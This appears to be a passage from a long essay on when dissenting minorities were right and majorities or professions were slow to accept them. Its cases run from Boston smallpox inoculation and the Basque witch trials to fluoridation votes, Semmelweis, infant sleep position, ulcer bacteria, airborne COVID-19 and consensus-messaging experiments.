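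Douglass and his allies eventually made Boylston agree to stop inoculating, but according to the James Lind Library, the epidemic was over by then. Boylston took his figures to London, where he published them in 1726. When smallpox returned to Boston in 1730, Douglass was among the doctors offering inoculation. He still thought Mather had been rash and Boylston's book was shoddy. But by then several reliable witnesses had published accounts of successful inoculations, the kind of evidence he had asked for. During an outbreak in the 1750s, Benjamin Franklin counted more than 2,100 inoculated people in the Boston area.

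### The inquisitor who checked

Most Bostonians in 1721 rejected smallpox inoculation, even though it worked. A century earlier, most people in the Basque Country believed false accusations of witchcraft, and they had hundreds of confessions to support them.

The panic on the Spanish side of the border began in the village of Zugarramurdi around the start of 1609. A young woman who had returned from France said she had attended witches' gatherings and named neighbours she had seen there. The case went to the Inquisition's court at Logroño, which had three judges. The most junior, Alonso de Salazar Frías, joined that summer. He went along with most of the convictions but objected to burning one of the women because he thought the proof was inadequate. The other two judges outvoted him. In November 1610, before an enormous crowd, the authorities burned six people alive, along with effigies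 of five others who had died in prison.

All six had denied being witches. Prisoners who confessed nearly always avoided being burned, so an innocent prisoner had as much reason to confess as a guilty one. Innocent prisoners were therefore about as likely to confess as guilty ones, and even a large number of such confessions proved very little.

The executions didn't calm anyone. According to Catholic World Report, almost 2,000 people, mostly children and young adolescents, had confessed or come under suspicion. Villagers themselves tortured suspects, more cruelly than the Inquisition did, to find the adults who had supposedly corrupted their children. A 14-year-old witch-finder from France later admitted taking bribes to accuse people.

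In 1611 the Inquisition sent Salazar to the region with an offer of pardon for anyone who confessed voluntarily. Gustav Henningsen's *The Witches' Advocate* (1980), the main modern account, reconstructs the journey from Salazar's own papers. In about eight months, Salazar dealt with 1,802 people, 1,384 of them children. About 80 people withdrew earlier confessions.

Salazar checked specific claims rather than debating whether witches existed. People had handed in 22 jars of ointments and powders that witches supposedly used. He had them tested on animals and examined by experts, and they were harmless fakes. He asked confessed witches separately where their gatherings took place and how they got there, and most of their answers conflicted. Some said that a gathering had taken place on a particular night, but his own secretaries had been at the spot that night and seen nobody. He reported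 that he had "not found a single proof, not even the slightest indication" of a real act of witchcraft.

Salazar also worked out where the stories came from. In one village near Pamplona, the accusations had started only after a friar came to preach about witches. He concluded that "there were neither witches nor bewitched until they were talked and written about". The confessions matched because the people who made them had heard the same sermons and answered the same leading questions.

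Salazar's two colleagues were not persuaded, because they thought that so many people could not have invented matching stories. That would have been a strong argument if the stories had been independent. The Inquisition's governing council in Madrid, which had the authority to decide, sided with Salazar in August 1614. It suspended the pending cases and issued new rules, many of which Salazar had drafted, but it didn't declare that witches were imaginary. Officials had to find out whether a supposed crime had happened, for example whether hail rather than a spell had ruined a crop. They also had to accept retractions, record any violence that witnesses had suffered, and refer cases to Madrid for a decision.

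Salazar had more support than the legend of a lone sceptic suggests. The bishop of Pamplona had also investigated the accusations and didn't believe them. The council had required local courts to consult it about witchcraft since 1526, when a committee of ten voted only six to four that witches really attended their gatherings. After a witch hunt in Barcelona in 1549, it had removed the inquisitor responsible. Salazar therefore gave his evidence to people who already knew such cases could go wrong.

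Most villagers probably went on believing in witches after 1614, but the Inquisition's courts no longer acted on that belief so readily. Local secular courts in Catalonia, which didn't have to follow the Inquisition's new rules, hanged many people for witchcraft in the following years. The two regions differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that Salazar's success owed more to the new rules than to any change in public opinion.

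### Towns that voted no

Americans have often voted directly on scientific questions. In January 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Early that month, residents were already complaining of rashes and weight gain, though delays had kept the city from adding any fluoride yet.

Early evidence that fluoride in drinking water reduced tooth decay was strong. Quimby and Bennett (1972), in *Fluoridation*, a report for the US Congress, describe a comparison of 18- and 19-year-olds in two Illinois cities. Those in Aurora, where the water naturally contained about as much fluoride as other cities were adding, had an average of 6.1 decayed, missing or filled teeth, compared with 11.9 in Rockford, where the water contained little fluoride. Most medical and dental associations backed fluoridation, and Quimby and Bennett considered the purely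 medical side of the argument "no contest".

Voters often disagreed. The figures in the table come from a review by Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Period | Local referendums | Share in which fluoridation won |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1967 | 1,009 | 41% |
| 1980–1988 | 150 | 36% |
| 1989–1994 | 32 | 59% |
| 2000 | 23 | 39% |

Voters rejected fluoridation about 600 times in the first period. San Antonio, Texas, was one of many cities where they overruled their own leaders. The council decided in 1966 to fluoridate the water, but The Wilson Quarterly's *San Antonio's Battle over Fluoridation* reports that voters defeated the plan 68% to 32%. The city finally approved fluoridation in 2000.

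Most communities never held a vote on fluoridation, however. In a 1956 national count, referendums had decided the question in only 6% of them. Councils and other public bodies were much more favourable than voters, adopting fluoridation about three times in four during the 1980s. This doesn't prove that holding a vote made rejection more likely, because towns where hardly anyone objected had little reason to hold one.

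### Why voters changed their minds

Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, notes that polls taken before a campaign often showed large majorities in favour of fluoridation, which dentists supported, but that the vote then went heavily against it. An explanation therefore has to account for the change in opinion as well as the result.

Some sociologists thought that people who felt powerless voted against fluoridation to defy the authorities. Surveys partly supported this idea, but it doesn't explain why the same town would favour fluoridation one month and reject it a few months later. It also fits poorly with a study of more than 700 cities by Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal, who found that the best-educated communities had the most trouble adopting it. Such places gave residents more say in local decisions, and so more opportunity to force a referendum.

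Harvey Sapolsky suggested that voters were confused because they heard apparent experts on both sides and couldn't tell how much more authority the American Dental Association had than, for instance, the American Academy of Nutrition. Since the experts seemed to disagree, voting no looked like the safe choice. This explains the late swing, but not why some campaigns created enough doubt to win and others didn't.

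Chadwick and colleagues describe another theory, in which mayors and civic groups stopped speaking up for fluoridation as a campaign turned nasty, and voters took their silence to mean the proposal had lost support. A few opponents could set this off. According to American City & County's *Fluoride*, 42 communities had started fluoridating their water and then stopped by late 1956. When researchers in Syracuse asked them why, nearly all blamed "a small, organized vocal public minority". In those towns, the majority may have given way to a minority that lacked good evidence.

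Martin objected that most of these researchers had assumed fluoridation was right, and so had treated opposition as a defect to explain. They ignored scientists who disagreed, such as Philip Sutton, who in 1960 criticised the methods of the main North American trials. The few dissenters didn't overturn the consensus, but Martin was right that some people who voted no were following scientists. Others thought a town shouldn't medicate everyone through the water supply. No trial could answer that objection, because a person can hold it while accepting that fluoride is safe and prevents decay. People could therefore vote against fluoridation without believing anything false.

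### Fluoride since 2024

The benefit of fluoridation has shrunk since the first votes, mainly because most people now use fluoride toothpaste. Chadwick and colleagues report that studies published between 1956 and 1979 found 50–70% less decay in children's permanent teeth, while later estimates ranged from 18% to 40%. In an October 2024 review, Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, estimated the benefit in studies since 1975 at about a quarter of a tooth per child, but could not rule out there being no benefit.

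Evidence about possible harm has also changed. In August 2024, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that exposure to fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre of water is associated with lower IQ in children. It found too little evidence to say whether 0.7 milligrams, the level now recommended in the United States, affects IQ. A month later, a federal judge ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to respond. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. *How Common Is Fluoridation?* (2025), from the pro-fluoridation Campaign for Dental Health, says the practice had been expanding steadily "until very recently".

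More reassuring evidence came in November 2025, when the sociologist Rob Warren and colleagues published a study of about 27,000 Americans whom researchers had followed since high school. Those who had grown up with recommended levels of fluoride did slightly better on school tests than those who hadn't, and no worse on cognitive tests around the age of 60. The researchers had to infer exposure from where people had lived.

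None of this shows that the voters who rejected fluoridation in the 1950s were right. They gave up a large benefit when few people had fluoride toothpaste, and the level that towns proposed, about one milligram per litre, was below the level at which the National Toxicology Program found an association with lower IQ. They also lacked the evidence that now worries some scientists. Many campaigners against fluoridation had warned of cancer or a communist plot. If fluoridation at today's levels turns out to be harmful, those campaigners will have reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. Voting no is easier to defend today, though, because the case for fluoridation is weaker than it was in 1955.

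### Caution and zeal

None of these minorities won over the general public first. Boylston took his figures to the Royal Society, Salazar reported to a council in Madrid, and fluoridation spread mainly through city councils. But officials could be wrong too. Boston's selectmen sided with the crowd, and Salazar's court burned six people before anyone tested what was in the alleged witches' jars.

Whether people could see the evidence for themselves also mattered. Bostonians could watch an inoculated neighbour recover within weeks, and anyone could test an ointment on an animal. But nobody can see the cavities that fluoride prevents, and a parent whose child has good teeth can't tell whether the water was responsible. This may be one reason Boston's doctors accepted inoculation in nine years, while Americans are still voting on fluoride after more than seventy.

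The majorities also made different kinds of mistakes. Bostonians and American voters rejected new interventions on healthy people, which is often a sensible default, and a town that rejects fluoride can vote again. The Basque villagers demanded action against their neighbours, and nobody could reverse the executions. Douglass and Salazar both insisted on direct evidence before acting, which delayed an effective treatment in Boston but stopped the Inquisition from burning more people in the Basque Country.

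## When did a profession overrule the few members who were right?

Few of the Americans who voted on fluoride could have checked the dentists' figures. Doctors can check each other's work, or at least repeat it, so better evidence ought to win sooner inside a profession than outside it. In four medical disputes where the dissenters were right, it took anything from about a year to about thirty years. (Cases picked for their outcome can't show how often dissenting doctors are right.)

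### Two clinics in Vienna

In the 1840s, Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students staffed Clinic 1, and midwives and their pupils staffed Clinic 2. Which clinic a woman entered depended largely on the day and time she arrived. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, killed so many women in Clinic 1 that some pregnant women tried to arrive on Clinic 2's days. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*, about 3 to 4% of women in Clinic 2 died.

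In March 1847, a pathologist at the hospital died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Clinic 1, noticed that the body showed the same damage as those of women with childbed fever. He concluded that doctors, unlike the midwives, who did no autopsies, were carrying particles from corpses to the delivery room on their hands. In mid-May, he had the staff of Clinic 1 start washing their hands in a chlorine solution.

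In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) recalculated the clinic's death rates from Semmelweis's figures.

| Period in Clinic 1 | Women | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846, no washing | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847, no washing | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April – May 1847, washing began in mid-May | 606 | 93 | 15.3% |
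| June 1847 – February 1849, chlorine washing | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, the death rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

The fall to 4.9% was awkward for Semmelweis because it came before anyone had washed their hands in chlorine. He explained that another doctor, Breit, had taken over his post that winter, and that Breit and his students rarely did autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who did autopsies regularly, came back in late March. This fits his theory very well, but a sceptic could just as easily have concluded that the death rate was going up and down by itself.

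The figures had other flaws. Healthier women were better at avoiding Clinic 1, which could explain part of the gap between the clinics, but not a sudden fall within one of them. Before the washing began, the hospital also moved many sick women out of Clinic 1, and the clinic's records omitted their deaths. If the hospital had secretly continued this, the improvement might not have been real. Stang and colleagues calculate that the records would have had to omit about 360 more deaths in 1848 to hide a death rate as high as that of 1846. They consider this unrealistic because the clinic recorded 45 deaths in 1848.

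### Seven months of results

Most of Semmelweis's colleagues never saw figures as good as these. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, argue that his friend Ferdinand von Hebra harmed him by announcing the results in late 1847. The death rate for the first seven months of washing was 3.04%. That autumn, doctors had examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then other patients without washing in between, because Semmelweis hadn't yet realised that infection could come from living patients.

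The death rate for the five months before was probably 7.8%, not the supposed 5.6%. Semmelweis's table lists 912 births for February 1847, but this is probably an error for 312, because every other month has about 300 births and the percentage printed beside the entry fits 312.

Professor Levy in Copenhagen thought the improvement was a statistical fluctuation, and that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails couldn't kill anyone. Johann Klein, who ran Clinic 1, also blamed natural variation. If deaths from childbed fever had been independent of each other, chance would have produced a fall from 5.6% to 3.0% less than one time in a thousand. But the disease came in waves. In 1841, the clinic's monthly death rate ranged from 0.7% to 22.6%, so seven fairly good months didn't prove much.

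The results for 1848 were much harder to dismiss, but Semmelweis didn't publish them until 1861. He wrote that he had believed he could "leave it to time to break a path for the truth". By then he was claiming that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever. His figures supported only the narrower claim that washing prevented most of the deaths in a clinic where doctors also did autopsies. Most doctors on the Continent still thought that bad air spread disease and that childbed fever had several causes, and nobody had yet shown that germs could cause it.

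Semmelweis was less isolated than is often claimed. Leading figures at the Vienna medical school supported him, and a notice from January 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his evidence "overwhelming testimony". Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston had already suspected that birth attendants spread puerperal fever. Lynøe and colleagues report that many European doctors adopted handwashing but rejected the theory behind it.

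But some of the resistance had little to do with evidence. Accepting Semmelweis's results meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. In 1848 Josef Skoda, who supported Semmelweis, persuaded the medical faculty to appoint a commission to examine the results. The faculty left Klein off the commission. He protested, and the ministry stopped it before it started work. Klein later refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment.

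After Semmelweis left, the clinic's staff washed their hands half-heartedly, and in 1854 its death rate reached 9.1%. If the rate had been the same as in 1848, about six in seven of the women who died there in 1854 would have lived. That estimate is hard to extend to the rest of Europe, because some doctors there washed their hands regardless of what they thought of the theory.

### Babies on their fronts

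The mistake about infant sleeping position probably killed far more people, though nobody lost a job over it. Babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the term for a baby's sudden, unexplained death.

The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) describes an early warning about babies sleeping on their fronts, a 1944 study by the New York pathologist Abramson. In the study, 68% of the infants who had died were on their fronts. Abramson thought they had suffocated, and health officials began telling parents to avoid the position. A year later, the paediatrician P. V. Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. He also complained that talk of suffocation made parents blame themselves. The campaign against front sleeping ended soon afterwards.

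Woolley's experiment was good evidence against one explanation of the deaths. It left no mechanism to explain why sleeping on the front was dangerous, but it did not show that the position was safe.

Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced the advice that followed through 83 books and pamphlets on baby care. Benjamin Spock, the best-known author, recommended that babies sleep on their backs in his 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. He argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, and that its head might become flat on one side. No trial had tested these arguments. Many other authors repeated them, so their agreement added little support to his position. The advice was never unanimous. Many books preferred the side, and one author warned in 1953 that parents should never let a baby sleep on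 its stomach. But some authors continued to recommend front sleeping until 1988.

By 1970, two studies had compared babies who died with healthy babies from the same area. Gilbert and colleagues combined them and found that the odds of sleeping on the front rather than the back were 2.93 times as high among the babies who died. With so little data, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.15 to 7.47. When Gilbert and colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the danger did not become statistically clear until 1986, after five studies.

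Nobody combined the results at the time. The researcher behind the 1970 study doubted his own finding because it was significant for the position in which babies usually slept but not for the one in which parents had found them. An American researcher reported that 85% of the babies who died in a large study had been on their fronts, then said the proportion was much the same among healthy babies but gave no figures. For the next 16 years no one published a study on the question, although several teams had collected data. The evidence was spread over three continents, rather like a hidden profile, and the first overview appeared in 1988.

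The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of SIDS anyway, for example because they are better off. While experts recommended front sleeping, these low-risk families used it, which made it look safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of death were about 2.95 times as high for front sleeping as for back sleeping, and in later studies they were 6.91 times as high. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the increase, that bereaved parents became less willing to report a position they now knew was dangerous, or more likely to remember it.

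When governments finally told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, sudden infant death syndrome fell by 50–70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that England and Wales had 11,000 excess deaths between 1974 and 1991, and that the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia had at least 50,000.

These are crude estimates. The one for England and Wales assumes that the death rate would have been as low from 1974 as it was just after the campaign of 1991. For that to happen, doctors would have had to act quickly on two small studies, and one of the researchers didn't trust his own result. If doctors had reasonably waited for the five studies available in 1986, the advice would still have changed about five years sooner. At roughly 600 excess deaths a year, that would have saved about 3,000 babies in England and Wales alone. Gilbert and colleagues fairly argue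 in their own defence that a review in 1970 would at least have prompted someone to publish more data.

### The ulcer bacterium

People who distrust medical orthodoxy often cite stomach ulcers. In the usual story, two Australians discovered that bacteria cause ulcers, but doctors were sure the cause was acid and stress and refused to listen. "Nobody believed them," according to *Publish or perish*, and Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* describes a medical elite that was wrong and didn't want to hear it.

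Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs in 1979. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. They announced the discovery in *The Lancet* in 1983 and published the full study there a year later.

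*Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes a mixed reception for Marshall's work. An Australian society of stomach specialists rejected his paper for its 1983 meeting, and *The Lancet*'s referees were negative about the full study. But microbiologists who heard him speak in Brussels that year were interested, and several soon found the bacterium in their own patients. Some researchers who set out to prove him wrong confirmed his results.

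The doubters had a good case at first. Finding bacteria in people with ulcers doesn't show which came first, since bacteria might settle in a damaged stomach. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and became ill, but he developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, rather than the ulcer reported in Discover's title. The acid theory also had evidence. Kimball Atwood points out in Science-Based Medicine that acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, though the ulcers usually came back once patients stopped taking them. Thagard calls the evidence for the bacterial theory in the mid-1980s "meager".

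In 1988, Marshall and his colleagues published better evidence from a trial with 100 patients. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who still did. One of the drugs, bismuth, might have helped ulcers heal other than by killing the bacteria, but later trials of other antibiotic treatments produced similar results. In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antimicrobial drugs for ulcer patients with the infection.

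That was 11 years after the first announcement but only six after the trial. Doctors' practice changed more slowly than expert opinion, and many were still prescribing antacids in 1996. The companies that made the two bestselling acid drugs had a lot to lose, but Thagard reports that they did not resist.

Some doctors had suspected bacteria long before Warren did, and the common claim that a single study ended their research is also doubtful. For that study, in 1954, the American specialist Eddy Palmer examined samples from 1,180 people with an unsuitable method and found no bacteria. Kevin Zollman used this case as a real example of the danger he had found in closely connected networks of scientists.

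In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann checked this by searching 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The bacterial theory had already lost nearly all its supporters, at least in English-language journals. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others had failed to repeat their results, and an operation that reduced acid seemed to work.

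John Lykoudis, a family doctor in a small Greek town who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, has a stronger claim to have been persecuted. He said he had treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. A year later, the authorities refused his proposal for a trial in which a state hospital would give 50 patients his treatment and 50 the usual one. In 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. Doctors had no good reason to believe him, because he had never seen the bacterium and his surviving notes don't record how each patient fared. These gaps in the evidence were reasons to run the trial, but he died in 1980 without getting one.

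The harm from the delay is hard to estimate. Patients whose ulcers kept returning took drugs for years or had surgery that antibiotics might have spared them. The infection also causes cancer, and *Managing dangerous liaisons* attributes about 80% of cases of the main type of stomach cancer to it. But the trials would have taken several years even if everyone had been open-minded, so only part of the time after 1983 was avoidable delay.

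### "Misinformation" about the air

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that the virus that causes COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and that saying otherwise was misinformation. It said the virus spread in large droplets, which soon fall to the ground, and on contaminated surfaces. Many scientists thought people were also catching it by inhaling aerosols, much smaller particles that can float for hours. If they were right, keeping a distance and washing hands wouldn't be enough indoors, and ventilation and good masks would matter much more.

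Evidence that aerosols spread the virus accumulated that spring. In March, one singer with symptoms attended a choir practice in Washington State, and health officials identified 52 cases among the other 60 people there. At a restaurant in Guangzhou, the virus spread between three families at neighbouring tables, though video showed no close contact between the families. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Within days, the WHO conceded that it couldn't rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.

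Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, describe how slowly health agencies accepted that COVID-19 was airborne. The WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020, acknowledged in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and in December 2021 stated plainly on one web page that the virus was airborne. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted airborne spread on its website in September 2020, removed the statement three days later, and acknowledged the importance of inhaling aerosols in May 2021.

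Jimenez and colleagues trace the resistance to Charles Chapin, an American health official who was trying to rid medicine of the ancient belief that bad air causes disease. In 1910, he argued that infections hardly ever spread through the air, and his view became standard. For decades, specialists treated the fact that people mostly infect those near them as evidence for droplets, although aerosols are also most concentrated close to the person breathing them out. Doctors came to accept a disease as airborne only if it clearly infected people in other rooms. If this history is right, the agreement among thousands of infection specialists in 2020 came largely from a single source more than a century old.

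The history comes from one side of the dispute, since its 23 authors include Morawska and several other prominent advocates of the airborne view. The other side had arguments too. Early in the pandemic, an infected person typically passed the virus to two or three others, far fewer than with measles, which everyone agrees is airborne. Those arguments justified uncertainty, but not a flat denial that the virus was airborne, let alone calling the idea misinformation, particularly when opening a window is so easy.

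In late 2022, the WHO's departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said the WHO should have called the COVID-19 virus airborne much earlier. In 2024 the organisation and several national health agencies dropped the distinction between droplets and aerosols and adopted the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of any size, which spread "through the air".

Jimenez and colleagues argue that earlier acceptance would have brought earlier advice on masks, ventilation and meeting outdoors, and less money spent on disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens. They don't estimate how many lives it would have saved, which would require guessing how many people and governments would have followed the advice.

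### Why each profession was slow

The causes of delay fall roughly into three kinds, and all four cases show some of each.

| Case | Weak evidence or no mechanism | Institutions | Social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwashing | Short results for a disease that came in waves; no germ theory | Klein's protest stopped the inquiry | Doctors would have had to admit causing deaths |
| Infant sleep | Two small studies; suffocation seemed unlikely | Nobody combined studies, and data went unpublished | Reluctance to make parents feel guilty |
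| Ulcers | No large treatment trial until 1988; acid drugs worked | A conference rejection and slow public funding | Marshall's forceful talks annoyed specialists |
| COVID-19 | Spread at close range fitted both theories | Mask shortages, and the cost of protecting staff and ventilating buildings | Defensiveness towards critics from other fields |

Timing gives some idea of what mattered most in each case. Doubters who mainly want better evidence should change their minds when they get it, and most ulcer specialists did so within about six years of the 1988 trial. There was hardly any dispute about infant sleep. Courage or humility would not have helped much there unless someone had also gathered the studies and combined their results.

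Klein's behaviour is harder to interpret. If he really thought the results were natural variation, he would probably have expected a commission to prove him right, so his protest suggests he had other worries. But he may simply have resented being left off it.

Around 1870 the surgeon Joseph Lister reported that antiseptics reduced deaths after surgery. He had data on only 75 patients, while Semmelweis had figures for thousands of women, yet surgeons accepted Lister's method quite quickly. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that Lister did better partly because he sprayed the air above the wound, which put no blame on the surgeon's hands. But by then Louis Pasteur had also proposed that microorganisms cause infection, which supplied the mechanism Semmelweis had lacked. Since both the blame and the mechanism had changed, comparing the two cases can't show whether doctors had rejected Semmelweis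 out of pride or because his theory made no sense to them.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO changed its recommendations before it changed its language. It was promoting ventilation, which helps only against airborne spread, five months before it acknowledged that aerosols were important. Around the time of that acknowledgement, a senior official told an interviewer that the virus could be airborne and that the organisation avoided the word. By then, lack of evidence can't have been the main reason for avoiding it. The official may have been protecting the organisation's reputation or worried about hospitals, where calling a disease airborne triggers strict and expensive rules on masks and isolation rooms.

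Doctors' motives for rejecting a claim are difficult to recover because in print they give scientific reasons, whatever their other reasons. It is even harder to tell how many rejected it because most of their colleagues had. Finding out would require comparing two groups of doctors who saw the same evidence but had different ideas about what the profession thought. The closest example is the reception of Marshall's early results, which microbiologists welcomed and stomach specialists didn't. But the microbiologists also knew more about bacteria and had less at stake in the theory that acid causes ulcers, so they may have been no more independent of their colleagues than the specialists were.

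## What happens when people are told that experts, or everyone, agree?

To test how the public responds to news of a consensus, researchers tell a random half of a sample that nearly all experts accept a claim, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone what they believe. Psychologists call such messages consensus messaging and have tested them mostly on climate change. Studies have found that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. But *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports that the public's estimates of this agreement averaged only 57–67% in recent studies.

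### The gateway belief model

The main theory of how these messages work is the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested in 2015. Suppose a woman thinks that 65% of climate scientists blame humans for climate change, then reads that 97% do. According to the model, she first raises her estimate. The higher estimate makes her surer that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and she worries about it more. These beliefs and her worry then make her more willing to support public action. Her estimate is the "gateway" because the message affects everything else by changing it first.

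Van der Linden's group, the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab, adds in *Gateway Belief Model* that the model describes changes from before the message to after it, and that changes later in the chain should be smaller than the first. Effects usually shrink from one step to the next. If a message raises a person's estimate of expert agreement by half a standard deviation, and each later step passes on a fifth of the change before it, their belief rises by 0.1 standard deviations, their worry by 0.02 and their support for action by 0.004. The model has several routes to support, and their effects add up, but the total effect it predicts is still small.

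Three large tests support this. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,527 people. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017) reported an American experiment with 6,301 people. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

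| What the message changed | American experiment | 43 experiments | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in what the scientists say | 0.14–0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | Not included | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | Not included | No direct effect |

(The American figures compare how much people changed, which tends to produce larger numbers than comparing their final answers.)

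An effect of 0.12 means that the average person who saw the message accepted the scientists' conclusion more firmly than about 55% of those who didn't see it, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The average person who saw the message also gave a higher estimate of scientists' agreement than 71% of those who didn't. People readily learn how many scientists agree, but their own beliefs move much less. In studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the average effects were smaller, at 0.36 on estimates and 0.08 on belief, and the effect on belief was no longer statistically significant.

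Whether the messages increase support for action is less certain. Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, pooled nine tests of the whole model, with 12,975 people, and found effects at every step, including on support for action. Zeng, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, also found increased support among 1,506 people in China, although the results only partly matched the chain the model describes. Van der Linden is an author of all these studies except van Stekelenburg and colleagues' meta-analysis, so it is reassuring that this separate team also found a small effect on belief.

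Most of these experiments measure people's opinions within minutes of the message. In one American study, by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov, the effect on belief was no longer detectable six months later. The results for vaccination are mixed. The experiments in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about ten points but found no evidence that this increased support for vaccination. However, *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* (2022) describes a large field study in the Czech Republic in which information about widespread trust in COVID-19 vaccines led more people to get vaccinated. This is stronger evidence than a small change in attitudes because the study measured vaccination itself.

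### Does the estimate cause the rest?

Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, reanalysed the 2015 experiment, which had 1,104 participants. People who saw a message about the 97% gave estimates of scientific agreement 12.8 points higher than the control group, who read about unrelated topics such as a new *Star Wars* cartoon. But on 100-point scales, the two groups differed by only 1.3 points in their belief that climate change was happening, 2.6 in how far they blamed humans, and 2.5 in both worry and support for action. None of these four differences was statistically significant. The original paper had reported changes in these attitudes for both groups combined, so readers couldn't see how little the groups differed.

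Kahan also objected that the links between the later steps are only correlations. The researchers chose at random who saw the message, but not whose estimate rose. If the people who raised their estimates most also came to worry more, the higher estimates may have caused the worry, but trust in scientists or a wish to please the experimenter could also explain both changes.

Van der Linden and colleagues replied that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed. By that measure, the message increased worry and the belief that humans are to blame. They added that the control group had only 115 members, which made small effects hard to detect, and that a message can work indirectly even when its overall effect isn't statistically clear. Their later experiment, with 6,301 people, found an overall effect on every attitude in the model.

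In that larger experiment, the message changed more than the estimates, contrary to Kahan's complaint, but the other changes were small. Participants who saw the message raised their estimates by about 17 points, but their support for action rose by only 0.08 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale. One reason may be that many Americans in these samples had little room to increase their scores. In the 2015 experiment, half the participants had scored at least 81 out of 100 for belief in climate change before they saw any message.

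The larger experiment doesn't show that the estimate causes the later changes, because it too randomized only the message. Landrum and Slater (2020), in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, see a further weakness in its data, because the "direct paths" from the message to later attitudes weren't significant. But those paths measure only the part of the message's effect that doesn't pass through the estimate, and the model predicts that this part is zero.

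Researchers usually measure support by asking whether people should do more or less about climate change. This question is also vague, because someone can answer "much more" while opposing every climate tax or regulation. Landrum and Slater recommend asking about specific policies instead.

### What does 97% tell people?

Stating consensus as a percentage makes it sound like a vote, though scientists reach it by testing claims against evidence. Landrum and Slater worry that people told that 97% of scientists agree may wonder what the other 3% know, and compare them to Galileo. People may also repeat the number without believing it. In the 2015 experiment, the most common estimate was 50% before the message and 97% after it, when nearly a third of those who saw the message gave exactly that number. In Deryugina and Shurchkov's study, 65% of people who saw a consensus message doubted that it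 accurately represented the views of all scientists.

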